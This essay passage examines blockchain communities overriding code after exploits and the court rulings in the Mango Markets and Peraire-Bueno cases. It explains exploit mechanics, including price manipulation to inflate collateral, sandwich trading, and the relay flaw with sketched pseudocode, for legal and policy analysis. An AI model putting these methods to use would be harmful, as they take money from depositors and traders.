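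That June, voters at Solend, a lending service on the Solana network, went further than Juno's. Their largest borrower had put up so much collateral that a forced sale might have crashed the market. Nelson (2022), in *Solana DeFi platform votes to control whale account via 'emergency powers'*, reports that they gave the company behind Solend the power to take over the account and sell about $20 million of the collateral privately. The borrower had not exploited anything. Juno's voters also feared a large holder, but they could point to a rule that the holding had broken. After an outcry, Solend's voters cancelled the company's new powers in a second vote the next day.

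### Freezing first and voting later

There was less doubt about what the attackers were doing in the exploits of 2025 and 2026, and the argument moved to who had the right to stop them. On 22 May 2025 someone drained $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network where people deposit tokens in trading pools in return for a share. Cetus (2025) traces the exploit to a coding error in a check for overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space a program has set aside for it. The attacker used a flash loan to push a pool's price down, then made a tiny deposit designed to cause an overflow. The faulty check missed it, and the contract credited the attacker with an enormous share of the pool. The attacker withdrew tokens against this share and then repeated the process.

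Sui's validators stopped processing transactions from two of the attacker's accounts, which held $162 million. They had an easier job than Ethereum's miners in 2016 because they could identify the transactions to reject by their signers, without running them first.

Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* describes the next step, an upgrade that would let another address act as each of the two accounts for one transaction published in advance. The upgrade could not be used on any other account. The money would go to a wallet with six keys, two each for Cetus, the Foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec, and any payment would need four of them.

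Validators voted on the proposal, with each vote weighted by the tokens staked with them. To pass, it needed more yes than no votes, and yes and no votes together had to represent more than half of all stake. The vote closed after two days, with validators representing 90.9% of the stake in favor and less than 1% against. The Foundation excluded its own stake to stay neutral, although it was also lending Cetus money to repay users and so had an interest in the result.

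The validators had already frozen the accounts before the vote, so voters could only choose between returning the money and leaving it frozen. Almost nobody wants to leave stolen money frozen forever, so the 90.9% result is weak evidence that people approved of the freeze itself. Aryan Sheikhalian, head of research at the investment firm CMT Digital, told Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, that "freeze first, govern later" made it easier to intervene again in cases with less justification. Sheikhalian still defended the decision as a genuine consensus and said the case would have been different if the validators had acted at a government's request.

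In November 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange that runs on many networks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) attributes the loss to a calculation that rounded in the wrong direction. An exchange contract has to round fractions of a token, and each time it rounds in the trader's favour, the trader gains a tiny amount that can add up over many trades.

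One of the affected networks, Gnosis Chain, trapped $9.4 million by restricting transfers to other networks. Returning the money required a hard fork, which Gnosis scheduled for 22 December. Batycka's *Gnosis Chain activates hard fork to recover $9.4M frozen during Balancer exploit* reports that the fork went ahead. Validators could support or reject it by choosing whether to install the new software. Philippe Schommers, Gnosis' head of infrastructure, warned that the network would penalise those who did not follow the majority, a penalty that Ethereum's dissenters did not face in 2016.

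The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* quotes people on both sides. Lefteris Karapetsas, who founded a portfolio-tracking service, argued that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". A user called TheVoidFreak wanted a strict framework in place before any fork. Schommers replied to critics that the fork would leave the chain's history alone. The DAO fork had also done so, but this did not satisfy Ethereum Classic's founders, who cared about whether a majority could reassign someone's coins. Schommers partly agreed with the critics, as he hoped for a future in which nobody had that power.

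Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, has a council of twelve that can override the code if nine members sign. In April 2026 an exploiter took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that issues a token backed by ether, and moved part of it, 30,766 ether, to Arbitrum. In one step, the council replaced one of the network's contracts with a version that could send transactions in somebody else's name, used it to move the ether out of the exploiter's reach, and restored the old contract.

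Most replies to the council's announcement, Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), approved of the rescue, but several asked what would prevent the council from doing the same to anyone else. One of these, from Robby Greenfield, noted that the function could impersonate any address, so only the council's judgement limited its use. Another commenter pointed out that nobody had published criteria for using it. One had the impression that the authorities had asked for the action, a situation Sheikhalian had distinguished from Sui's.

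According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), Arbitrum's token holders later voted 90.96% in favor of sending the ether to a relief fund for the victims, but a US court had already restricted the transfer because other creditors claimed the money. The relief fund did not depend on the seizure. By the end of April it had secured over $300 million in contributions from other projects and individuals, more than four times the value of the seized ether, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*.

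### Interventions that bystanders paid for

Unlike the interventions on Sui, Gnosis and Arbitrum, the one on Cronos, a network backed by the exchange Crypto.com, affected other users' balances. On 30 August 2026 someone used the same method as the Fern trader against Tectonic, a lending service on Cronos. They drove up the price of TONIC, a thinly traded token, about 100-fold within minutes and used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million.

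Cronos halted, and its validators restored the chain to the last block before the exploit. According to Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, this erased 10,961 blocks, or one hour and 54 minutes of transactions, including those unrelated to the exploit. A shopkeeper who had handed over goods for a payment made during that time would have lost the money. The rewind recovered about $111.2 million. The other $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, whose records Cronos couldn't change.

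Three weeks later, validators on Cosmos Hub stopped their network for about 24 hours over an exploit that involved no bug and no false price. Neutron, a related network that its developers had stopped expanding, let its token holders vote on who controlled some of its applications. According to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, someone spent $20,200 on enough tokens to win such a vote and took over two applications holding $9.5 million. During the halt, the validators jointly moved 1.73 million ATOM from the attacker's account to a wallet controlled by a group of companies that run validators. The attacker got away with $1.8 million.

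The attacker followed the letter of the rules, since the tokens were for sale and the vote passed. Juno's majority had also used a vote to take someone's tokens, but the two votes had different purposes. Neutron's depositors had accepted that token holders would manage the applications, not empty them. The validators couldn't see this from the vote count, so they had to judge what the voting rule was for.

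### Bounties and consent in advance

When an exploiter is out of reach, a community can offer to let them keep part of the money if they return the rest, as Mango Markets' token holders voted to do in 2022. Sometimes the exploiter makes contact first. In September 2026 someone withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid Network, a system for moving bitcoin more quickly. In a message attached to the transaction, the senders called themselves white hats and asked Liquid to contact them. After some discussion they returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept about 600, or 15%, worth some $48 million. White says the remainder was probably a bounty, but lists the incident as a theft by "claimed whitehats".

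The transactions fit both rescue and extortion, because someone moving vulnerable money to safety for a fee and someone demanding payment for its return would both keep part of it and give back the rest. If Liquid agreed to the fee, it did so while the other side held $320 million, so its consent is very weak evidence that the fee was fair or that Liquid welcomed the withdrawal.

The Security Alliance, a non-profit group of security researchers, has tried to solve this with a safe harbour agreement that projects adopt in advance. The project names an address for recovered money, sets the bounty and promises not to sue anyone who follows the terms. The agreement covers rescues from an exploit that is under way or about to start, but it does not protect anyone who starts an attack themselves.

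Suppose thieves are draining two lending contracts that share a bug, and $10 million remains in each. A programmer uses the bug to take the remaining $10 million from each contract. The first contract's owners have adopted the agreement with a bounty of 5%, so this is an authorised rescue, and the programmer sends the money to the address the owners named and is owed $500,000. The second contract's owners have agreed to nothing, so the same function calls may be a rescue or a theft, depending on what the programmer does next and whether anyone believes them.

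Projects that sign the agreement evidently don't think their code already gives people permission to exploit it, as "code is law" would imply. If it did, the projects would have no need to grant permission in a separate document.

The agreement can't bind a prosecutor, and the people who adopt it are consenting on behalf of depositors who may never have heard of it. But the depositors' interest is fairly clear, because otherwise a thief takes the money.

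### What predicts an intervention?

The table compares decisions in which a community either changed the ledger or left it unchanged. Sums are the amounts in dispute at the time of the decision, unless stated otherwise.

| Case | Sum | Who had the money | Cost to bystanders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 2018 | 513,000 ether (about $150M when locked) | Nobody could use it | Risk of a split | Refused |
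| Compound, 2021 | 363,000 COMP (about $109M) | Users who claimed it | Diluted holdings | Appeal; 45% returned |
| Juno, 2022 | About 3M JUNO (about $38M by May) | CCN | None directly | Seized, then misdirected |
| Sui, 2025 | $162M | Exploiter | None directly | Recovered |
| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | $9.4M | Exploiter | Compulsory software update | Recovered |
| Arbitrum, 2026 | About $71M | Exploiter | None directly | Seized; court dispute |
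| Cronos, 2026 | $120.4M | Exploiter | Nearly two hours of transactions | $111.2M recovered |
| Cosmos Hub, 2026 | 1.73M ATOM | Exploiter | 24-hour halt | Seized |

The size of the loss is a poor predictor of whether a community will override the code. Gnosis Chain forked over a $9.4 million loss, while Ethereum refused to fork over losses many times larger. Cronos overrode the code despite serious harm to bystanders. The type of loophole also seems to have made no difference, since communities have overridden the results of coding errors, a manipulated price, a badly enforced cap and a purchased vote.

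Each network could recover only money that had not yet left it, but having the money within reach was not enough, as the Parity case shows. Parity's ether could not move, so nobody had to hurry. In every case where a community used force, somebody else held the money and might soon have moved it. CCN's tokens, for example, took 28 days to unlock, and one supporter of the seizure warned that three weeks of planning would give the holder time to sell.

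The evidence is less clear on whether it mattered who the victims were. Sui and Gnosis Chain rescued ordinary depositors, and opponents of EIP-999 complained about helping the rich. But the community also refused to help hundreds of people and companies whose wallets had stopped working and who had no connection to Parity's founders.

The number of people who have to agree probably matters more. Ethereum took five weeks to organise a fork in 2016, which is far too slow when an exploiter can move the money within minutes. Arbitrum needed only nine signatures. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist rewinds because nobody can realistically coordinate thousands of independent operators, but the 2016 fork shows that this is too strong. The Balancer exploit is a rough test, because the same attackers used the same bug on several networks. They took far more on Ethereum than on Gnosis Chain,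 yet Gnosis Chain forked and Ethereum did not.

Eight cases are too few to settle much, and only one is a clear refusal by people who had the power to act. The sample also favors interventions, because seizures and forks make news, while after most exploits the community never considers intervening and there is no vote to count. The later interventions took place on newer networks with fewer validators, so they could reflect a difference in who was deciding rather than a change in attitudes.

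The votes are a weak measure of opinion because they are weighted by coins. Sui's 90.9% was a share of stake. Validators voted on behalf of the holders, who had two days to move their stake elsewhere if they disagreed. A few large holders can decide such a vote, and on Neutron one buyer decided a vote by spending $20,200. None of these communities held a binding vote that counted each person once, or gave extra weight to the users who lost money.

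## Why were the Mango Markets convictions overturned?

In October 2022, Mango Markets' token holders also voted on what to do about an exploit. They let the exploiter keep tens of millions of dollars and promised not to pursue criminal charges. US prosecutors, who had made no such promise, charged a trader named Avraham Eisenberg that December. A jury convicted him on all three counts in April 2024. The trial judge, Arun Subramanian of the federal court in Manhattan, overturned all three convictions in May 2025.

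Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had told the platform anything false. He set aside the other two convictions because prosecutors had held the trial in the wrong part of the country, though he found ample evidence that Eisenberg had manipulated a price. DL News reported the ruling under the headline *‘Code is law’ just won in court in victory for DeFi*, which fits at most one of the three counts.

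### Half an hour of trading

Mango Markets ran on the Solana network and let people deposit cryptocurrency, borrow against it and trade. It offered perpetuals, which are bets on a token's price with no end date. When the price rises, the buyer gains what the seller loses. Mango counted these gains as collateral while the bet was still open, so a user could borrow other users' deposits against them.

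According to Subramanian's opinion, Eisenberg deposited about $5 million in each of two accounts on 11 October 2022 and used them to take both sides of the same trade in perpetuals on MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges whose prices fed Mango's oracle. The price rose sharply, and within about half an hour he had withdrawn more than $100 million.

Betting against oneself worked because the losing account could lose only the money in it, while the winning account could borrow against its gain. To use invented numbers, suppose the position covers 400 million tokens at 4 cents each. Every extra cent moves $4 million from the selling account to the buying account. At 34 cents, the buying account is ahead by $120 million (400 million × $0.30) and the selling account is behind by the same amount, so the two together have gained nothing. The trader then borrows against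 the buying account's gain, abandons both accounts and stops buying MNGO. The price falls back and the $120 million gain disappears, but the trader keeps the money borrowed from depositors.

Eisenberg's collateral was, in effect, a debt that his own second account owed him and could never have paid, whereas the Fern trader's was a token that kept some value after the price fell. Eisenberg's method carried some risk, because he had to buy on several exchanges while anyone else could sell to him at the inflated price. In Werner and colleagues' terms, it was an economic exploit rather than a technical one.

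### The settlement and the public defence

Eisenberg offered to return part of the money if Mango's users would not pursue criminal charges. He used tokens he had taken from the platform to vote for a first version of the deal, which did not pass. Under the version that passed, he returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million. Mango DAO's treasury covered the rest of the depositors' losses.

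Four days after the exploit, Eisenberg wrote on social media that he had taken part in a "highly profitable trading strategy". DL News' *Eisenberg defence leans into ‘code is law’ in closing argument* quotes his further claim that he had used Mango as designed, "even if the development team did not fully anticipate all the consequences". He conceded a gap between what the developers' code allowed and what they expected, but his defence was that the gap was their responsibility.

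The vote is weak evidence that Mango's community accepted this view, because the victims were bargaining with someone who already had their money, as with the bitcoin taken from Liquid. Most of them presumably preferred recovering a large part of it to a long lawsuit. They could promise not to seek criminal charges, but the US government decided whether to prosecute.

### What the prosecution had to prove

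Wire fraud carried the longest maximum sentence of the three charges, 20 years. It means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended to defraud someone and made a material misrepresentation, which is a false or misleading statement capable of influencing the decision of the person or system that receives it. The US Supreme Court restated the principle in *Kousisis v. United States*, the day before Subramanian's ruling. In a passage that White quotes, the court wrote that someone commits fraud when he "uses a material misstatement to trick a victim into a contract" that requires handing over money or property. The victim does not have to lose money.

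Commodities manipulation, which carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, doesn't require the defendant to have made a statement to anyone. The prosecution must show that the defendant could influence a price, meant to do so, and caused an artificial price, meaning one that ordinary supply and demand had not produced.

The third charge, commodities fraud, also carried up to 10 years. It covers deceptive or manipulative schemes connected with commodities or swaps, which are a type of financial contract. Prosecutors said MNGO perpetuals were swaps. Such a scheme can include false statements, but also trades that mislead other people about the market.

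The trial lasted about a week. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*, prosecutors told the jury that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal", and the defence answered that Mango had allowed the trades. Eisenberg's lawyer, Brian Klein, argued that the platform was "its own little rule-maker", that it didn't ask users for their names or whether they meant to keep up their collateral, and that anything it let them do was by definition within the rules.

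Klein admitted that Eisenberg had traded with himself to raise the price of MNGO, but said the perpetual was a separate asset whose price Eisenberg had not manipulated. The distinction is thin, because the perpetual was a bet on the price of MNGO and Eisenberg won it by moving that price.

Both sides spent much of their closing arguments on what Eisenberg had believed. DL News reports that he flew to Israel on the day a journalist identified him, and that he had searched online for "FBI surveillance", a prison called Otisville and a list of extraditions from Israel. He had also moved the money through a series of wallets. Klein replied that Eisenberg had sent it to a wallet under his own name, had not used a mixing service to disguise its origin, and had sued the exchange AscendEX to get some of his cryptocurrency released. Klein said that Eisenberg made the trip because of threats on Mango's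 message board, and that the searches showed only that he was unsure about the law.

The jury evidently preferred the prosecution's account. But this evidence was mostly about intent. A person can expect to be arrested without having lied to anyone, and the prosecution still had to prove a false statement to establish wire fraud.

### The test for acquittal after a verdict

Later in 2024, Eisenberg asked Subramanian for a judgment of acquittal or, failing that, a new trial. To decide whether to acquit, the judge must draw every reasonable inference in the prosecution's favour and ask whether any rational juror could have found each element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. He may not decide which witnesses to believe or which version of events is more likely. If the evidence for any element is inadequate, the conviction fails, however strong the evidence on the others.

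Judges seldom overturn guilty verdicts in this way. The test did not require Subramanian to find that Eisenberg was honest or that the exploit was fair, and his ruling depended on the evidence prosecutors presented at this trial.

### "Just the word 'borrow'"

The government had two theories about what Eisenberg had misrepresented to Mango. One was that he had implied he would repay the loans. The other was that, by pressing the borrow button, he had given the impression that his collateral was valuable.

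Breaking a promise is normally a civil matter, but it is fraud if the person never meant to keep the promise, because they lied about their intentions. The first theory therefore needed a promise, and Judge Subramanian could not find one. Mango had no terms of service, and the trial evidence did not show that it required borrowers to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow'", he wrote, as quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. He added that the developers could have labelled the same function "access collateral", and that there was no evidence that using it created any obligation, whatever people usually understand by borrowing.

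He rejected the second theory because Eisenberg had not told Mango what his collateral was worth. The platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", he wrote, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

Someone who types a false salary into a bank's online loan form has lied, even if only a computer reads it. Mango's form had no field for a statement like that. Eisenberg asked for an amount, and the program looked up a price, did the arithmetic and paid. He had caused that price, but Subramanian did not think that causing it amounted to making a claim about it.

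The phrase "actual value" is open to challenge. Mango's oracle, like the Fern lender's, reported a real market price, but the position was worth that much only while Eisenberg kept buying.

### Two cases about traders at Deutsche Bank

People can mislead without saying anything false. For example, a customer who orders a meal in a restaurant implies that they intend to pay. It is hard to decide which implications to read into a silent act, and Subramanian relied on two appeals court decisions from 2022 that reached opposite results.

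The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in New York, decided *United States v. Connolly*. The case concerned Libor, an interest rate that helped set the terms of loans around the world. Each day a group of banks submitted the rates at which they could borrow, and an administrator dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. Traders at Deutsche Bank asked the colleagues who prepared its submissions to raise or lower them slightly to benefit the traders' own bets.

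A jury convicted two former Deutsche Bank traders of fraud after prosecutors argued that submitting a rate implied the bank had not adjusted it to help its traders. The Second Circuit reversed the convictions. The banks were answering a hypothetical question, and the government had not proved that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. No rule at the time told banks to ignore their trading positions, so submitting a rate did not certify that the bank had ignored them.

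In *United States v. Chanu*, two other Deutsche Bank traders had placed large orders for gold and silver futures that they intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Other traders see a large order, infer demand at that price and adjust their own prices, and the spoofer then trades at the resulting price. The defendants argued that their orders were genuine because anyone could have accepted one before they cancelled it.

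The Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld their convictions. The exchange's rules required traders to place orders in good faith and not with the aim of cancelling them. Each order therefore carried an implied promise that the trader was willing to complete it, which these traders were unwilling to do.

Eisenberg's case resembled *Chanu* in that he also traded to move a price that others relied on. But on the wire fraud count, Judge Subramanian put it closer to *Connolly*. Mango had no rule about why users could borrow or what they could do to the price of their collateral, so the judge could not infer a promise about either from a click.

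This reasoning makes the outcome depend heavily on whether a platform has written terms. If Mango had required borrowers to accept terms promising repayment and stating that they had not manipulated the price of their collateral, the government would have had a false statement to point to, even if the code were the same. A supporter of "code is law" would find this odd, because they believe the code already settles what is allowed.

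Many developers of decentralised services avoid terms of service because they don't want to look like a company with customers and legal duties. Under Subramanian's reasoning, this leaves their depositors with less protection from wire fraud law than the clients of an ordinary exchange have.

### Manipulating a price without lying to Mango

The commodities charges did not depend on what Eisenberg had told Mango. He argued that everything he did was lawful because the platform's functions permitted it. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), an analysis by the US law firm WilmerHale, points out that this argument did not apply to his purchases of MNGO on other exchanges. A platform's code can help define what its users expect from one another, but the people trading on those exchanges had not agreed to deal on Mango's terms. The judge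 assessed those purchases by their effect on the wider market.

Subramanian therefore looked for a false statement to the lender when he considered wire fraud, and found none, but for commodities fraud the deception could lie in the trading itself. People normally take a rising price as a sign that buyers want the token. Eisenberg wanted the token's price to be high for half an hour, and on this evidence the judge was willing to treat the price as manipulated.

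The two conclusions are in some tension. It is strange to say that a program measured the "actual value" of Eisenberg's collateral by reading a price if Eisenberg made that price artificial. The conclusions can be reconciled because a program can correctly report an artificial price. Manipulation depends on how the price came about, while wire fraud depends on what the defendant conveyed to the victim.

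A person can commit fraud without saying anything. A car dealer who winds back an odometer deceives the buyer even if he never mentions the mileage. Eisenberg likewise raised the price of MNGO, knowing that the lender would rely on it. The comparison isn't exact, because the odometer shows a distance the car did not travel, while traders really did sell MNGO at the inflated price. Still, it is the most natural way to argue that he misled Mango, and the argument doesn't depend on the word "borrow" being a promise.

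Eisenberg also invoked the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Subramanian refused to apply the rule, which is based on fair notice, the idea that people should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids.

That seems right for the manipulation charge. The prosecutor who spoke last at the trial said that laws against fraud and manipulation "go way back", to before computers, and the ban on deliberately creating an artificial price is no less clear when one of the markets runs on a blockchain. Eisenberg's search history included "criminal and regulatory enforcement of market manipulation", so he had at least identified the law that might apply.

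Lack of notice is a more serious problem when prosecutors have to read an unwritten promise into a new kind of software. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group, made a general version of this argument in support of the Peraire-Bueno brothers. Inner City Press (2026) quotes the group's claim that due process requires the government to make new rules for novel technologies "through lawmaking, not prosecutions". Another Manhattan judge acquitted the brothers of wire fraud in November 2026 because they had told no lie. The group's argument would go too far if it exempted every old crime committed with a new tool, but it is stronger when nobody can say what the rule was until a court has decided what a button meant.

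### The wrong courthouse

The US Constitution requires the government to try a crime in the state and district where the defendant committed it. This protects people from having to defend themselves far from home in a court the prosecution has picked. Eisenberg made his trades from Puerto Rico, but prosecutors charged him in the Southern District of New York.

Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), another law firm's analysis, describes the two links to the district the government offered. First, AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg bought MNGO, used a vendor called HD Consulting, and some of the vendor's staff in Manhattan helped identify the manipulation. Second, a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie, a city in the district, tried to withdraw MNGO and failed because of the false price.

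Neither the detection of the manipulation nor the investor's failed withdrawal was enough to establish venue, which requires conduct that forms an essential part of the crime. Other people detect a manipulation after it has happened. The failed withdrawal was a consequence of the manipulation, and Eisenberg did not need it to commit the offence. If a single affected user were sufficient, prosecutors could bring a case about a global platform almost anywhere.

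The wire fraud conviction had the same defect, as Venable notes, so it failed for two independent reasons. The table shows how the three counts differ.

| Charge | Did it need a false statement to Mango? | Why the conviction fell | Can prosecutors try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Yes | No material misrepresentation; wrong venue | Only if they win on appeal |
| Commodities fraud | No, deceptive trading could be enough | Wrong venue | Yes, in a proper district |
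| Commodities manipulation | No | Wrong venue | Yes, in a proper district |

An acquittal normally prevents a second trial, but a mistake about venue does not. The Justice Department therefore had to decide whether to prosecute the two vacated charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The usual five-year time limit for federal crimes would run out in October 2027 for these trades.

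In *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) do not read the ruling as an endorsement of "code is law". They are right, because a court that accepted "code is law" would have held that there was nothing to try, and would have had no reason to discuss which district should try Eisenberg for manipulation. Their title is wrong about the procedure, however, since no appeals court had yet considered the case.

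Eisenberg is still serving a four-year prison sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him over the Mango exploit. He pleaded guilty to that charge, and the ruling on the exploit did not affect that conviction.

### The government's appeal

MLex's *US appeals judge's acquittal of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Eisenberg* reported that prosecutors had given notice of appeal. They filed their brief with the Second Circuit on 22 December 2025. They can appeal because the jury had already found Eisenberg guilty, so a win could restore that verdict without a second trial. The appeals court applies the test for acquittal without deferring to Subramanian's view of the evidence.

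In the brief, prosecutors first argue that to "borrow" something ordinarily means to take it intending to return it, usually with interest. They add that fraud doesn't require a written loan agreement or a formal negotiation, and that the Second Circuit regularly upholds convictions of people who attracted investors with promises that weren't in any contract.

Subramanian's remark that the button could have been labeled something else does not fully answer this, because people understand a statement by the words it contains. Mango's depositors earned interest because borrowers paid it, and they might have been less willing to deposit if the button had been labeled "take". But Mango, like the Fern lender, relied on collateral rather than on its borrowers' good faith. Anyone who understood this would have read "borrow" as meaning less than it does at a bank.

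The brief's second point is harder to dismiss. According to DL News, prosecutors say Mango's user guide defined what borrowing involved. Under the guide, borrowers had to pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio", a measure of collateral against debt, above 0% until they repaid the loan. The prosecutors accuse Subramanian of ignoring this evidence.

If the guide did say so, the judge's statement that there was "no evidence" of any obligation looks too strong. The guide could show what Mango's users understood by the word, even though it was not a contract and Eisenberg had not signed it. A juror who combined the guide with the dictionary could reasonably conclude that pressing the button implied an intention to repay, and the test requires the court to give the prosecution the benefit of that inference.

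Eisenberg's side can answer that the guide describes how the software behaves. Mango's program added interest to the debt automatically, and if the ratio fell too low, other users could seize and sell the collateral. On this reading, "must" states a consequence, as in "you must keep the tank filled or the engine will stop", rather than requiring a promise. Both readings are plausible, which favours the government, because choosing between them is the jury's job.

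The implied promise to repay would also have to be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to lend, and the government's position is weaker on this point. Mango's program checked only the collateral, so it would have made the same decision whether or not the borrower planned to repay. It is hard to see how a promise to repay could have influenced that decision.

Prosecutors respond that people controlled Mango's code and could change or pause it, as they did after the exploit. They compare the code to the software that banks use to approve loans and brokers use to approve trades. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can defraud a machine, because that claim would make it legal to lie to a bank that had automated its loan desk.

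This reply works less well against Subramanian, who had not relied on that claim. He asked what false information Eisenberg had given, and a loan applicant gives a bank's software statements that may be true or false. The ability to pause Mango would help prosecutors more if they could show that its developers were watching and left it running because they thought the loans were ordinary borrowing. If that is not what happened, the developers stopped the platform after seeing the money leave, and nothing Eisenberg had implied about repayment affected what they did.

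The odometer argument avoids most of these difficulties. The collateral's price was the one thing the program checked, so a false impression of that price would plainly be material. The government would still have to show that pushing up the price counted as a representation to Mango. *Connolly* is an obstacle if the Second Circuit agrees that Mango's lack of a rule on the subject is decisive. The court could instead distinguish the Libor traders, whose bank might really have borrowed at the rates it submitted, from someone whose collateral had no lasting value at the price he had created.

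To restore the wire fraud verdict, the government has to win on both the meaning of "borrow" and venue. If it won only on "borrow", the reason for the acquittal would be gone, but the government could expect at most another trial somewhere else.

No Second Circuit decision had been reported by early December 2026. Until that court rules, Subramanian's reading of wire fraud is one trial judge's opinion, which other judges may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

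Two US regulators had also sued Eisenberg in January 2023. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission accused him of fraud and manipulation involving swaps, and the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of manipulating MNGO, which it classed as a security. The criminal ruling did not end either suit. A regulator in a civil case only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and the constitutional rule about where to hold a criminal trial doesn't apply. Mango's depositors could also have claims in civil court, where someone may have to return money even if they took it without lying.

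## Why did a judge acquit the brothers who exploited Ethereum's block-building software?

Unlike Eisenberg, who never typed a false statement into Mango Markets, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno sent false data to a computer that served Ethereum's validators. They took roughly $25 million from other traders within about 12 seconds in April 2023. Judge Jessica Clarke, who sits in the same Manhattan court as Subramanian, acquitted them on 16 November 2026. The program that received the false data never examined it, and she held that a falsehood with no effect on its recipient could not support a conviction for wire fraud.

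### Trading around other people's orders

Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. A transaction usually waits in a public queue, where anyone can read it, until it gets into a block. The network picks one validator at random to propose each block. Programmers call the profit from choosing and ordering a block's transactions maximal extractable value, or MEV.

Sandwich trading is a common way to earn it. A bot finds a waiting order to buy a token, buys the same token first, lets the order push the price up, and then sells. The person who placed the order gets fewer tokens, and the bot's owner keeps the profit.

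Suppose a trading pool holds $1,000 and 1,000 tokens, and follows the same pricing rule as the Fern pool. Somebody offers $10,000 for however many tokens that will buy. Without interference, the order would buy about 909 tokens. The table shows what happens when a bot sandwiches the order, and when someone can rearrange the bot's trades.

| Step | The bot owner's plan | The trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bot pays $99,000 for 990 tokens | Bot pays $99,000 for 990 tokens |
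| 2 | The order pays $10,000 for about one token | The attacker sells 990 tokens for $99,000 |
| 3 | Bot sells 990 tokens for about $109,000 | Bot holds 990 tokens that the pool would buy for less than $500 |

The bot's first purchase is a terrible trade on its own, since it pays $100 each for tokens that cost $1 a moment earlier. It makes sense only because the bot will sell them back almost immediately. If the order in the middle disappears, the bot can still sell and recover its $99,000. But if someone else sells into the pool first, that person collects the bot's money. The attacker in the table needs only 990 tokens to do this, bought elsewhere for about $1 each.

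At the brothers' trial, prosecutors showed the jury a real purchase of this kind. *Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that a bot swapped $2.3 million in USDC, a dollar-pegged coin, for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens before the brothers interrupted the sequence.

### How MEV-Boost keeps a block secret

A bot's owner can't safely put a purchase like that in the public queue, where another bot could do to it what it does to others. Nor can the owner show it to the validator, who controls the order of the block. MEV-Boost, open-source software that the research company Flashbots introduced in 2022, is supposed to solve this problem. Most of Ethereum's validators use it, and it works as follows:

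1. The bot sends its trades to a specialist called a builder, on the understanding that they will run in the given order or not at all.
2. The builder assembles a complete block and offers the validator a payment for using it.
3. A relay, a go-between that both sides trust, receives the block. It shows the validator the payment and the block's header, which summarises the contents without revealing them.
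4. The validator signs the header and returns it.
5. The relay releases the contents and publishes the block.

The validator's signature makes it safe to reveal the trades. Ethereum penalises a validator that signs two different blocks for the same 12-second slot, so signing the header is supposed to commit the validator to that block before it can see what is inside. This protects bots from validators, but not the people whose orders the bots sandwich.

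### Eight baits and two zeros

The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report, relates prosecutors' claim that the brothers plotted the exploit for months. They ran 16 validators, according to the indictment. Ethereum had more than half a million validators at the time, so the brothers could expect a turn to propose a block about once every five days. When one came, the exploit went like this:

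1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, each an offer to buy a thinly traded token.
2. Sandwich bots bought the same tokens ahead of the baits, and a builder put the trades into a block.
3. The brothers' validator received the header through a relay called Ultrasound. It returned a signed header in which two important fields were set to zero.
4. The relay accepted the signature, did not check the two fields, and handed over the contents of the block.
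5. The brothers kept the bots' purchases, replaced their own baits with sales of the same tokens, and published the new block.

In simplified form, the relay's program did this:

```
receive(signed header):
    if the signature is invalid, stop
    send the block's contents to the validator
    publish the block
    # missing: if the header's other fields are wrong, stop
```

One of the zeroed fields should have identified the previous block, and the other should have summarised the state of the network after the new block. The brothers used zeros deliberately. The relay would normally publish the builder's block as soon as the validator signed for it, and if other computers had accepted that block first, the bots' sandwiches would have gone ahead. The zeros made the block invalid, so the other computers rejected it and the brothers could publish their own version.

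The false data was therefore very important to the plan, but it worked without anyone believing it. The relay ignored the fields containing the data, and the computers that read those fields detected that they were wrong.

Ethereum penalised the brothers' validator for signing two blocks for one slot. The validator lost about one ether (roughly $1,800 at the time) from its deposit and could no longer take part in the network.

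### From the indictment to a hung jury

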